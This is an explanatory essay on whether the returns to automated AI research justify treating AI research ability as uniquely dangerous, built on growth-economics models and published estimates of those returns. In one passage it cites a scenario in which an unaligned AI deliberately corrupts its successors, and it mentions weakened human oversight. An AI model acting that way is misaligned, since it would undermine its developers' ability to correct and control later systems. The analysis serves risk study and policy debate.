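# Do the returns to automated AI research justify singling out AI research ability as uniquely dangerous?

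## Why is AI research ability singled out from other AI abilities?

AI research ability is how well an AI system does the work of improving AI, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Advanced systems have other abilities, such as finding security holes in software or answering questions about biology, but some proposals to restrict AI single out research ability because it feeds back on itself. A system that is good at AI research can help build a successor that is better at it, and that successor can do the same. Whether this feedback is strong enough to set research ability apart is a quantitative question, and most attempts to answer it borrow from the economics of growth.

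The argument dates back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations leave out the condition that follows, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* includes: "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control. Good still thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

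Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers found in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument depends on an increase in intelligence always bringing a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he called a proportionality thesis. Suppose instead that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence levels off about a fifth above its starting point.

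Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it requires only a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggested programming ability as one candidate. Most of the capacities that people hope for or fear, such as doing science or creating weapons, may not amplify themselves. They would grow explosively only to the extent that they increase along with a capacity that does. On this argument, AI research ability is special because it could raise every other ability, including ones nobody set out to improve.

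### How AI systems get better

Developers can improve AI by using more computing hardware (compute) or by improving the software, which here means everything else, including the training method, the structure of the model, the data, and the programs that let the model use tools such as a web browser. Scale accounts for most of the difference between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly nonsense. An example of software progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that turns a model that only imitates internet text into a helpful assistant.

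AI can help design both algorithms and chips, so progress in either software or hardware can form a feedback loop, but the software loop is much quicker. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because a company can put an improved system to work on research and development (R&D) almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

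Training a model sets its internal numbers from large amounts of data, and can take three months or more for a leading model. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute every time the model does a piece of work. Software progress can reduce the compute needed for either. Forethought reports OpenAI measurements showing that, in image recognition, the compute needed to run the best systems for the same results fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

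Researchers express such gains as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use GPT-2's skill at predicting text as the fixed level. Algorithmic progress cut the computation needed to train a model to that level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency on this measure rose by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

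A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a model of the same quality with less compute, or a better model with the same compute. The effects of these two options on the feedback loop are hard to compare. If a model needs half the compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can get a more capable researcher, but nobody knows how many ordinary ones that researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues call this uncertainty frustrating. It matters because existing estimates of the loop's strength are based on training efficiency.

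An AI company uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces the models that the company releases. Experimental compute tests ideas, for instance by training a small model with an altered structure to see whether it learns faster. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 per cent into experiments. An automated researcher therefore needs both inference compute to run and experimental compute to test its ideas.

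### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a phrase that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised and may have coined. People use it to mean different things. A note from two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, sorts the current meanings. Some people count any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others require AI to do the whole job alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the phrase in the last sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains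 quickly fizzle out.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see a compounding gain in productivity. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, instead distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better systems, from a "hard" one, in which a system rewrites its own workings while keeping its memories and goals. The case for singling out AI research ability needs only the easy version.

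The confusion also appears in public debate. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. In the same article Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calls the pursuit of fully autonomous RSI "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The two statements are compatible because they concern different things. A law against RSI would cover ordinary coding assistants if it used Thickstun's sense of the term, but under Anthropic's definition it would have covered nothing that existed when the company published that definition.

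Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. If a company's staff and hardware stay fixed while its algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in nine, then in seven, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the doublings take twelve months, then sixteen, then twenty-one, progress is slowing down, even though AI may be doing all of the research. A laboratory that keeps a constant human staff can still meet the definition. With this definition, measurements could settle the dispute.

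"Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that reach infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and in practice it marks where a model stops describing reality. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which could physically happen. When better software alone drives that compression, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

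### The modern case and its rival

In these terms, the case for treating research ability as uniquely dangerous has five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do more of it, and do it better.
3. The growing research effort outruns diminishing returns, so progress accelerates.
4. The faster progress extends to dangerous abilities, beyond skill at AI research itself.
5. No other AI ability has a feedback loop as strong.

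Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect that AI will automate AI research before most other work. The work is almost entirely digital, many of its results have clear measures of success, and AI companies have both unmatched data on their own workflows and a commercial motive to use it. AI systems already write most of the code at leading companies, but Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in AI's ability to choose which problems deserve attention.

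Once AI systems reach expert level, copying them makes the research workforce enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level system needs no more compute to run than today's systems, and that the company uses all its inference compute for research.

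A large workforce makes progress faster, but it does not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating. Good ideas may become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and additional researchers may duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute, some tasks may resist automation, and adding researchers does not shorten a long training run. Economists summarise the balance between the growing workforce and the growing difficulty in one number, the returns to research. After full automation, progress accelerates if this number is above one. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favours acceleration, but they call it preliminary and mixed.

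AI research could accelerate without other fields doing the same. An AI can quickly test whether a change to a training algorithm helps, whereas a change to a drug has to go through slow and costly trials. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy, and show that the narrow kind could accelerate alone. Anthropic expects research skills to transfer to the rest of science. If they do, Chan and colleagues foresee less time to prepare for AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks, weaker human oversight of AI development, and more power for whoever controls the leading systems. Ord adds that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

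Chan and colleagues aim to show that an explosion is possible and serious, so they don't need to claim that no other ability has as strong a feedback loop as AI research. A policy that singles out research ability does depend on that claim. Feedback loops are common in technology: better chips run better tools for designing chips, and any AI ability that earns money can fund more compute. So AI research would have to be unique in the strength and speed of its loop.

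Restriction proposals from 2026 rely on this reasoning. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research, and Ord mentions speed limits on monthly capability gains and bans on certain approaches to recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, is seeking risk thresholds for systems with RSI capabilities.

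Opponents of singling out AI research ability can accept that AI will do most AI research. If each advance adds more to the difficulty of finding the next one than to research capacity, automation will bring a burst of progress that then fades. Regulators would then judge research ability as they judge other capabilities, by the harm it makes possible, and it might not rank high. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in itself, whereas a model that is good at tuning training code does harm mainly through its successors, which regulators could test in turn. Restricting research ability would also sacrifice some benefits, because the same skill makes AI cheaper and can speed up AI safety research.

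History supports this view. Agriculture, computer hardware and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. But the products of those fields, such as better varieties of wheat, did little of the research, whereas a better AI system adds to the workforce that will design the next one.

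## Ideas get harder to find, so why might AI research speed up?

For three decades, economists have mostly used a single equation to study whether research effort can outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Charles Jones proposed it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to correct a false prediction of earlier growth models. In the best-known of these, by Paul Romer, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. But the number of scientists and engineers in American R&D had risen about fivefold since 1950, and growth had not sped up. Jones kept Romer's view that growth comes from research but dropped the assumption that research stays equally easy.

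### Why a fixed research staff slows down

In the notation that most writers on AI use, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means the quality of the software, such as its algorithmic efficiency. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The first exponent, λ, measures duplication. If λ is one, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The second exponent, β, measures the "fishing out" effect, in which people find the easy ideas first. The larger β is, the more each advance makes the next one harder to find.

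Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which technology improves each year:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the right side and growth depends only on the number of researchers, which is Romer's result. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so a β of one halves it and a β of two cuts it to a quarter. Technology still improves without limit, but grows roughly as time to the power 1/β, which is slower than any exponential.

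American corn is an example of a β of one. In an essay on this debate, the OECD notes that agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. As a percentage of the yield, the yearly gain fell from 1.5 per cent to 1.0 per cent. On Jones's definition, that fall means ideas were getting harder to find. Some economists would say they were not, since the same research kept adding the same number of bushels. For AI the percentage matters more, because better software multiplies the research workforce, and whether research speeds up depends on the size of that multiple.

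To keep the growth rate constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows by g_L per cent a year and technology by g_A per cent, L^λ grows at λ × g_L and A^β at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A / g_L = λ/β = r

The returns to research, r, are therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 0.5, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year supports technological growth of 2 per cent a year. The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that research produces technological growth but can sustain it only if research effort keeps growing. This is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

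Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The two definitions agree when research effort grows at a steady rate, because the total then grows at that rate too. Under either definition, economists can estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI has automated anything.

### How much harder ideas have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the largest attempt to measure the difficulty of research. For each of many industries, products and firms, they divided the growth rate of some technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing R&D spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If Romer's model were right, research productivity would stay constant,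 but it fell in almost every case they studied.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate, and research productivity has fallen by about 5 per cent a year, halving about every 14 years.

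Bloom and colleagues calculated β from these declines by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology improved. They set λ to one, so r is 1/β.

| Field | Difficulty (β) | Returns to research (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law), 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Sales of listed US companies | 1.1 | 0.9 |
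| US agriculture, 1970–2007 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| The whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Research productivity fell at a similar speed in chips and in the economy as a whole, but r is about sixteen times as large for chips because chip researchers got more for their effort. The semiconductor industry multiplied its research effort by 18 and got roughly three million times as many transistors on a chip, while the economy multiplied its research effort by 23 over a longer period and got a far smaller gain in productivity. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but r is still above one if β is below λ. Chip design meets both conditions, so the finding that ideas get harder to find is not by itself evidence against an acceleration in AI.

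The growing difficulty of finding ideas would still have slowed progress in chips a great deal if the industry had never hired more researchers. With λ at one and β at 0.2, a workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have increased the number of transistors per chip about a thousandfold by 2014. By then, growth would have slowed from about 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent.

The values of r in the table are too high for a software feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in money, which pays for laboratories and equipment as well as people. In such a loop, labour grows while the hardware stays fixed, and increasing labour alone brings lower returns than increasing labour and equipment together.

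The values of β also depend on which research one counts. The two values for corn differ because the lower one includes research on crop protection as well as research on better seed. The OECD's example counts all agricultural research and implies a β of about one for the same crop. A narrower count usually shows research growing faster, which makes ideas look harder to find.

The value of r also depends on the units used to measure output. Someone who measured chips by the square of the number of transistors would record twice the growth rate for the same research, and r would double although nothing about the industry had changed. In the table, the semiconductor industry has an r of 5 when the output is transistors per chip and 2.5 when it is the industry's productivity. So we can't tell whether research is easier in chips than in the whole economy by comparing an r of 5 with an r of 0.3.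 The threshold of one is meaningful only when A is measured in a unit that translates directly into research labour, so that doubling A is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers.

Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer study that disputes whether ideas are getting harder to find. The study covers 45 years of patents by all US firms. It finds that patents per unit of R&D have been rising, and that patenting shows no systematic decline after accounting for research inputs. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, then ideas are no harder to find than they were, and the problem arises somewhere in turning them into economic growth. This matters less for AI than it seems to, because β in Jones's equation describes how much improvement a given amount of research yields. A laboratory that produced more and more papers for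 smaller and smaller gains in efficiency would still have a high β.

### What changes when AI does the research

People did the research in all these fields, but over a long enough period better technology did increase the number of researchers. For most of human history it fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord cites a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size, so the population grew faster than exponentially. This pattern ended when richer societies began to have fewer children, and since then economists have mostly treated the number of researchers as something technology does not determine.

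AI could restore the link, with copies of a program taking the place of children. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month and papers are the only source of progress. At first the hardware can run only one researcher. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two.

Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of the workforce takes one researcher two papers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six and the third eighteen. Two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, so progress keeps slowing even as the workforce doubles. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three, which two researchers write in a month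 and a half. Each later doubling is quicker still, and an infinite number would fit into eight months from the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time. The first case corresponds to an r of 0.63 and the second to 1.7.

Jones's equation gives the same result in general form. If AI does all the research, the effective amount of research labour is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

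L = C × A

Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made essentially this move in 1985. Putting C × A in place of L in the equation for the growth rate gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of compute, A is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes. A rise in A now enlarges the research workforce, which raises the growth rate with strength λ, but also makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers it with strength β. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

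- **r below one (λ smaller than β).** Each doubling takes longer than the last. A still rises without limit in the model, but ever more slowly in percentage terms. This is the fizzle.
- **r equal to one (λ equal to β).** The larger workforce exactly offsets the greater difficulty, and A grows exponentially at a constant rate.
- **r above one (λ larger than β).** Each doubling takes less time than the last. This is a self-sustaining acceleration, and if the exponents never changed it would lead to a singularity.

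Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β on A in the equation for dA/dt. The threshold for acceleration is one under both definitions, but other values differ. For Moore's law, for example, r is 5 under the definition used here and 1.8 under Ord's.

The historical values of β show how much the closed loop would matter. Suppose each doubling of transistors per chip had also doubled the number of chip designers, at no cost. With β at 0.2 and λ at one, each doubling would have taken 57 per cent as long as the last, so if the first took 24 months, the next three would have taken 14, 8 and 4.5 months. With the whole economy's β of 3.1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, even if machines did all the research.

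Even when r is below one, closing the loop speeds up research compared with a fixed human staff, so automation can still be useful or dangerous. If β is two and λ is one, technology grows only as the square root of time with a fixed staff, but in direct proportion to time with the loop closed. Automation can also bring a large one-off jump in the workforce, which raises the growth rate at once whatever the value of r. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. The value of r therefore determines whether research speeds up or slows down after automation, while its pace at the moment of automation depends on the size of the workforce.

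### From a threshold to a date

Chan and colleagues set this model's parameters by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39, so it rises by a factor of about 1.31 each time A doubles, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

If each doubling makes progress 1.31 times as fast, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software progress alone doubles training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a constant pace. By then, a year's worth of progress at the original speed would take about five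 weeks.

All these times scale with the length of the first doubling. On the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, training efficiency has doubled about every nine months. Starting from that pace, the nine doublings would take nearly three years instead of 17 months. Chan and colleagues also leave out the one-off jump in the workforce. Forethought guesses that this jump could cut the doubling time to a month or two at the moment of full automation, in which case the nine doublings would take four to eight months.

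A λ of 1.40 is odd because Jones's theory caps λ at one, on the grounds that researchers who work at the same time can duplicate one another's efforts. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One explanation is that r, the ratio of λ to β, can be estimated from historical data much more precisely than either number alone. When research effort and technology have both grown steadily, r is one growth rate divided by the other, and many pairs of exponents fit the same history. For example, λ could be one and β 0.72, which also gives an r of about 1.4. The gap between λ and β would then be 0.28 instead of 0.39, each doubling would take 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would come after about 23 months. The data on r are therefore better evidence of whether progress accelerates than of how quickly it does so.

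The conclusion that progress accelerates at all depends most on the assumption that research labour rises in proportion to A. That assumption is reasonable if A measures how efficiently models run, but Chan and colleagues use estimates of training efficiency, and they call inferring a number of researchers from those estimates "potentially questionable".

The network model of Cunningham and colleagues multiplies the elasticities along a feedback loop, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. If a 1 per cent gain in training efficiency adds only s per cent to effective research labour, the exponent in the growth rate becomes sλ − β, and progress accelerates only if s times r is above one. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, s has to be above 0.72. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth 60 per cent more researchers instead of 100 per cent more, s would be 0.68 and progress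 would slow down instead of accelerating.

The proportional rule could also understate the value of a more capable model. Chan and colleagues observe that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, s would be above one. Ord makes a related point about models that treat A purely as efficiency. In these models, the amount of labour explodes but each worker's intelligence stays the same. Ord regards them as something of a lower bound, since an AI company could also use its automated researchers to make its AI smarter.

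The 17-month estimate rests on three further assumptions. Chan and colleagues assume no shortage of data or of compute for experiments. They also keep λ and β constant while software improves about 500-fold, although they accept that r must eventually fall below one as AI approaches physical and computational limits. Finally, they assume that an equation economists have tested on growth of a few per cent a year still holds at several hundred per cent. It may not hold when the number of researchers doubles in two weeks rather than a decade, because some problems have to be solved in sequence. The calculation is best read as showing that an r moderately above one, if it lasted, would be enough to change the pace of AI progress within a couple of years.

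### Why full automation matters

Good's argument concerns a machine that can do all of the design work. The economics are quite different when machines do only most of the research, as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) explains. The paper treats AI as the latest form of automation, following more than 200 years of automation through steam, electricity and computers. Any theory in which automation makes growth explode has to explain why those two centuries of automation have not done so.

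Their explanation draws on the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When some tasks become much more productive and others do not, the productive ones become cheap and the others make up most of the total cost. Farming, the standard example, became so productive that it shrank to a small part of the economy, and further gains there now add little to overall growth. Growth may then depend less on what people or machines do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

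The same logic applies inside a laboratory. Suppose AI writes all the code and runs all the experiments, but people still have to choose the problems and interpret the results. If each kind of work is useless without the other, a tenfold increase in AI labour soon means that experiments finish faster than people can interpret them. In the condition above, s is large while AI labour is scarce and shrinks towards zero as that labour becomes abundant. However high r is, s times r eventually falls below one, and the acceleration stops.

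Full automation removes that limit. In the version of their model where machines perform every research task, Aghion and colleagues replace researchers with capital, meaning machines and equipment. Capital can accumulate in a way that a human population cannot. New ideas raise output, some of the output buys more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If this feedback is strong enough relative to the growing difficulty of research, growth accelerates towards a singularity. The software loop is shorter because better software enlarges the research workforce without requiring more machines.

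This makes the last few per cent of automation unusually important in the long run. A laboratory that has automated 99 per cent of its tasks may be far faster than one that has automated half, because its staff can concentrate on the remaining 1 per cent, but human staff still set a ceiling for both. Only full automation removes that ceiling, and even then research accelerates only if λ exceeds β. At the difficulty that Bloom and colleagues found for the economy as a whole, a fully automated research sector would slow down.

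## How large are the returns to AI research, as measured?

Economists estimate r from the work of human researchers by choosing a measure of software quality and a measure of research effort, then comparing how fast the two have grown. Suppose the training efficiency of language models triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings, while the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold, which is about 1.2 doublings. Then r is 1.6 divided by 1.2, or roughly 1.3.

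The hard part is choosing how to measure software quality and research effort. Software quality could be measured by the compute needed to train a model, the compute needed to run it, or the data needed to train it. Research effort could be measured by papers, authors, staff, spending or experiments. Published central estimates of the returns run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the intervals around them include 1.

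### Chess and other software

Computer chess has the best data. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in a 2024 paper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published their summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Each Stockfish update comes with an estimate of how much it raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Extra computing time also raises the rating, at a known rate, so the researchers could convert each update's gain into an equivalent increase in computing time. An update that helps as much as doubling the computing time counts as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

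This gave an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. An r of 1 is just over one standard error higher, so chess is weak evidence for a fizzle and does not rule out an acceleration. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort, because it reflects how many experiments the developers could run, while the software loop multiplies researchers.

For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. The researchers started from a wide range of plausible values for r and used each field's growth rate to narrow it. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published in each field. With one data point per field, they could not check whether Jones's equation fits the history.

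The central results Forethought lists are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. None of the four is significantly above one. Epoch AI trusts its chess estimate most, because chess has the best data. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition, because it is closer to the systems that might one day do AI research. These four values and the chess estimate are all far above the 0.3 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, which Epoch AI recalculated as 0.25.

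Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r is about four. But close to half of the families hardly improved, so a slightly different selection of algorithms could have given a much lower estimate. Considering all these fields together, and allowing for progress missing from the data, Forethought guessed that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed.

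### Language models

Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns again in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the same statistical method but measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues based their 17-month calculation on these three fields.

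The 90 per cent credible intervals, which have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09 for image recognition, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above one. This is the most direct evidence in these data for an acceleration, since language models are the systems most likely to automate research. But it depends on whether papers about language processing are a good measure of the effort that improved language models.

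Ho and Whitfill's second method does without papers. It treats research effort as a mixture of staff and compute at one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. If software has improved at a steady rate, then r is again the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort:

r = g_A / [ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L]

Here g_A is the growth rate of training efficiency, g_K is that of OpenAI's compute and g_L is that of its staff. The weight ε is the elasticity of research effort to compute, the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 a year multiplies a quantity by e^1.1, or about three, each year.

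- **Training efficiency:** g_A is 1.1, or about threefold a year.
- **Compute:** g_K is 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- **Staff:** g_L is 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- **Weight on compute:** ε is 0.67.

Nobody has measured ε directly. Ho and Whitfill inferred it from a standard result in economics, that in a competitive market the elasticity of output with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59 per cent. A second calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader set of R&D costs, gives about 75 per cent. The value of 0.67 is the average of the two.

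Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. The budget shares hardly affect this result, since a compute weight of 0.59 gives 0.99 and a weight of 0.75 gives 0.93. Leaving compute out raises r to 1.3. The second method gives a value below one because it counts compute as part of research effort, and OpenAI's compute grew faster than its staff. If compute stopped growing, the returns to extra labour alone would be lower still.

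Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates r by dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone. Staff at frontier labs have grown at a rate of about 0.86 a year since late 2022, and Tadepalli's pooled estimate for efficiency growth is 0.92, so r is 1.07. In Tadepalli's model, r is only one of two returns that must exceed one.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses existing data. It starts from the 1.4 estimate for image recognition, corrects it for several biases and arrives at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

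| Source | Field | Measure of quality | Measure of effort | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | Playing strength, converted to compute | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90%) |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Authors | 1.6 | Includes one |
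| Epoch AI | Linear programming | Solver efficiency | Authors | 1.1 | Includes one |
| Epoch AI | Logic problems | Solver efficiency | Authors | 3.5 | Includes one |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Algorithms in general | Efficiency on large problems | Programmers and graduates | About 4 | None |
| Forethought, March 2025 | AI software | Judgement from the fields above | Judgement | 1 to 4 | None |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
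| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Data needed for training | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None |
| Forethought, August 2025 | AI software | Corrected from image recognition | Corrected from image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (judgement) |
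| Tadepalli | AI software | Mainly running efficiency | Staff of AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

These thirteen measurements are not all independent, because several rows reuse the same estimates of efficiency growth and both of Forethought's overall figures build on Epoch AI's work. The cluster of values a little above one is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the measures of effort miss

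The calculation uses only growth rates, so leaving out some research effort distorts the result only if that effort grew at a different rate from the effort that was counted. There is little reason to expect the two rates to match. Language models rely on ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of them, uses "residual connections", which owe much to work on image recognition. Counting every paper on image recognition would not solve the problem, because most of them contributed nothing to language models. Chan and colleagues conclude that such proxies could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

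OpenAI's figures leave out universities, whose research the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the leading companies', so including them would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. The error could be large. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, while the leading laboratories' headcount has grown by roughly 140 per cent. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by the slower rate would give an r above four. But university ideas may contribute less than their number implies, because academics can't check whether an idea works at the scale of a leading model.

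### What the measures of quality miss

Most of the estimates use training efficiency, so the test for acceleration is whether s times r is above one, where s converts gains in training efficiency into gains in research labour.

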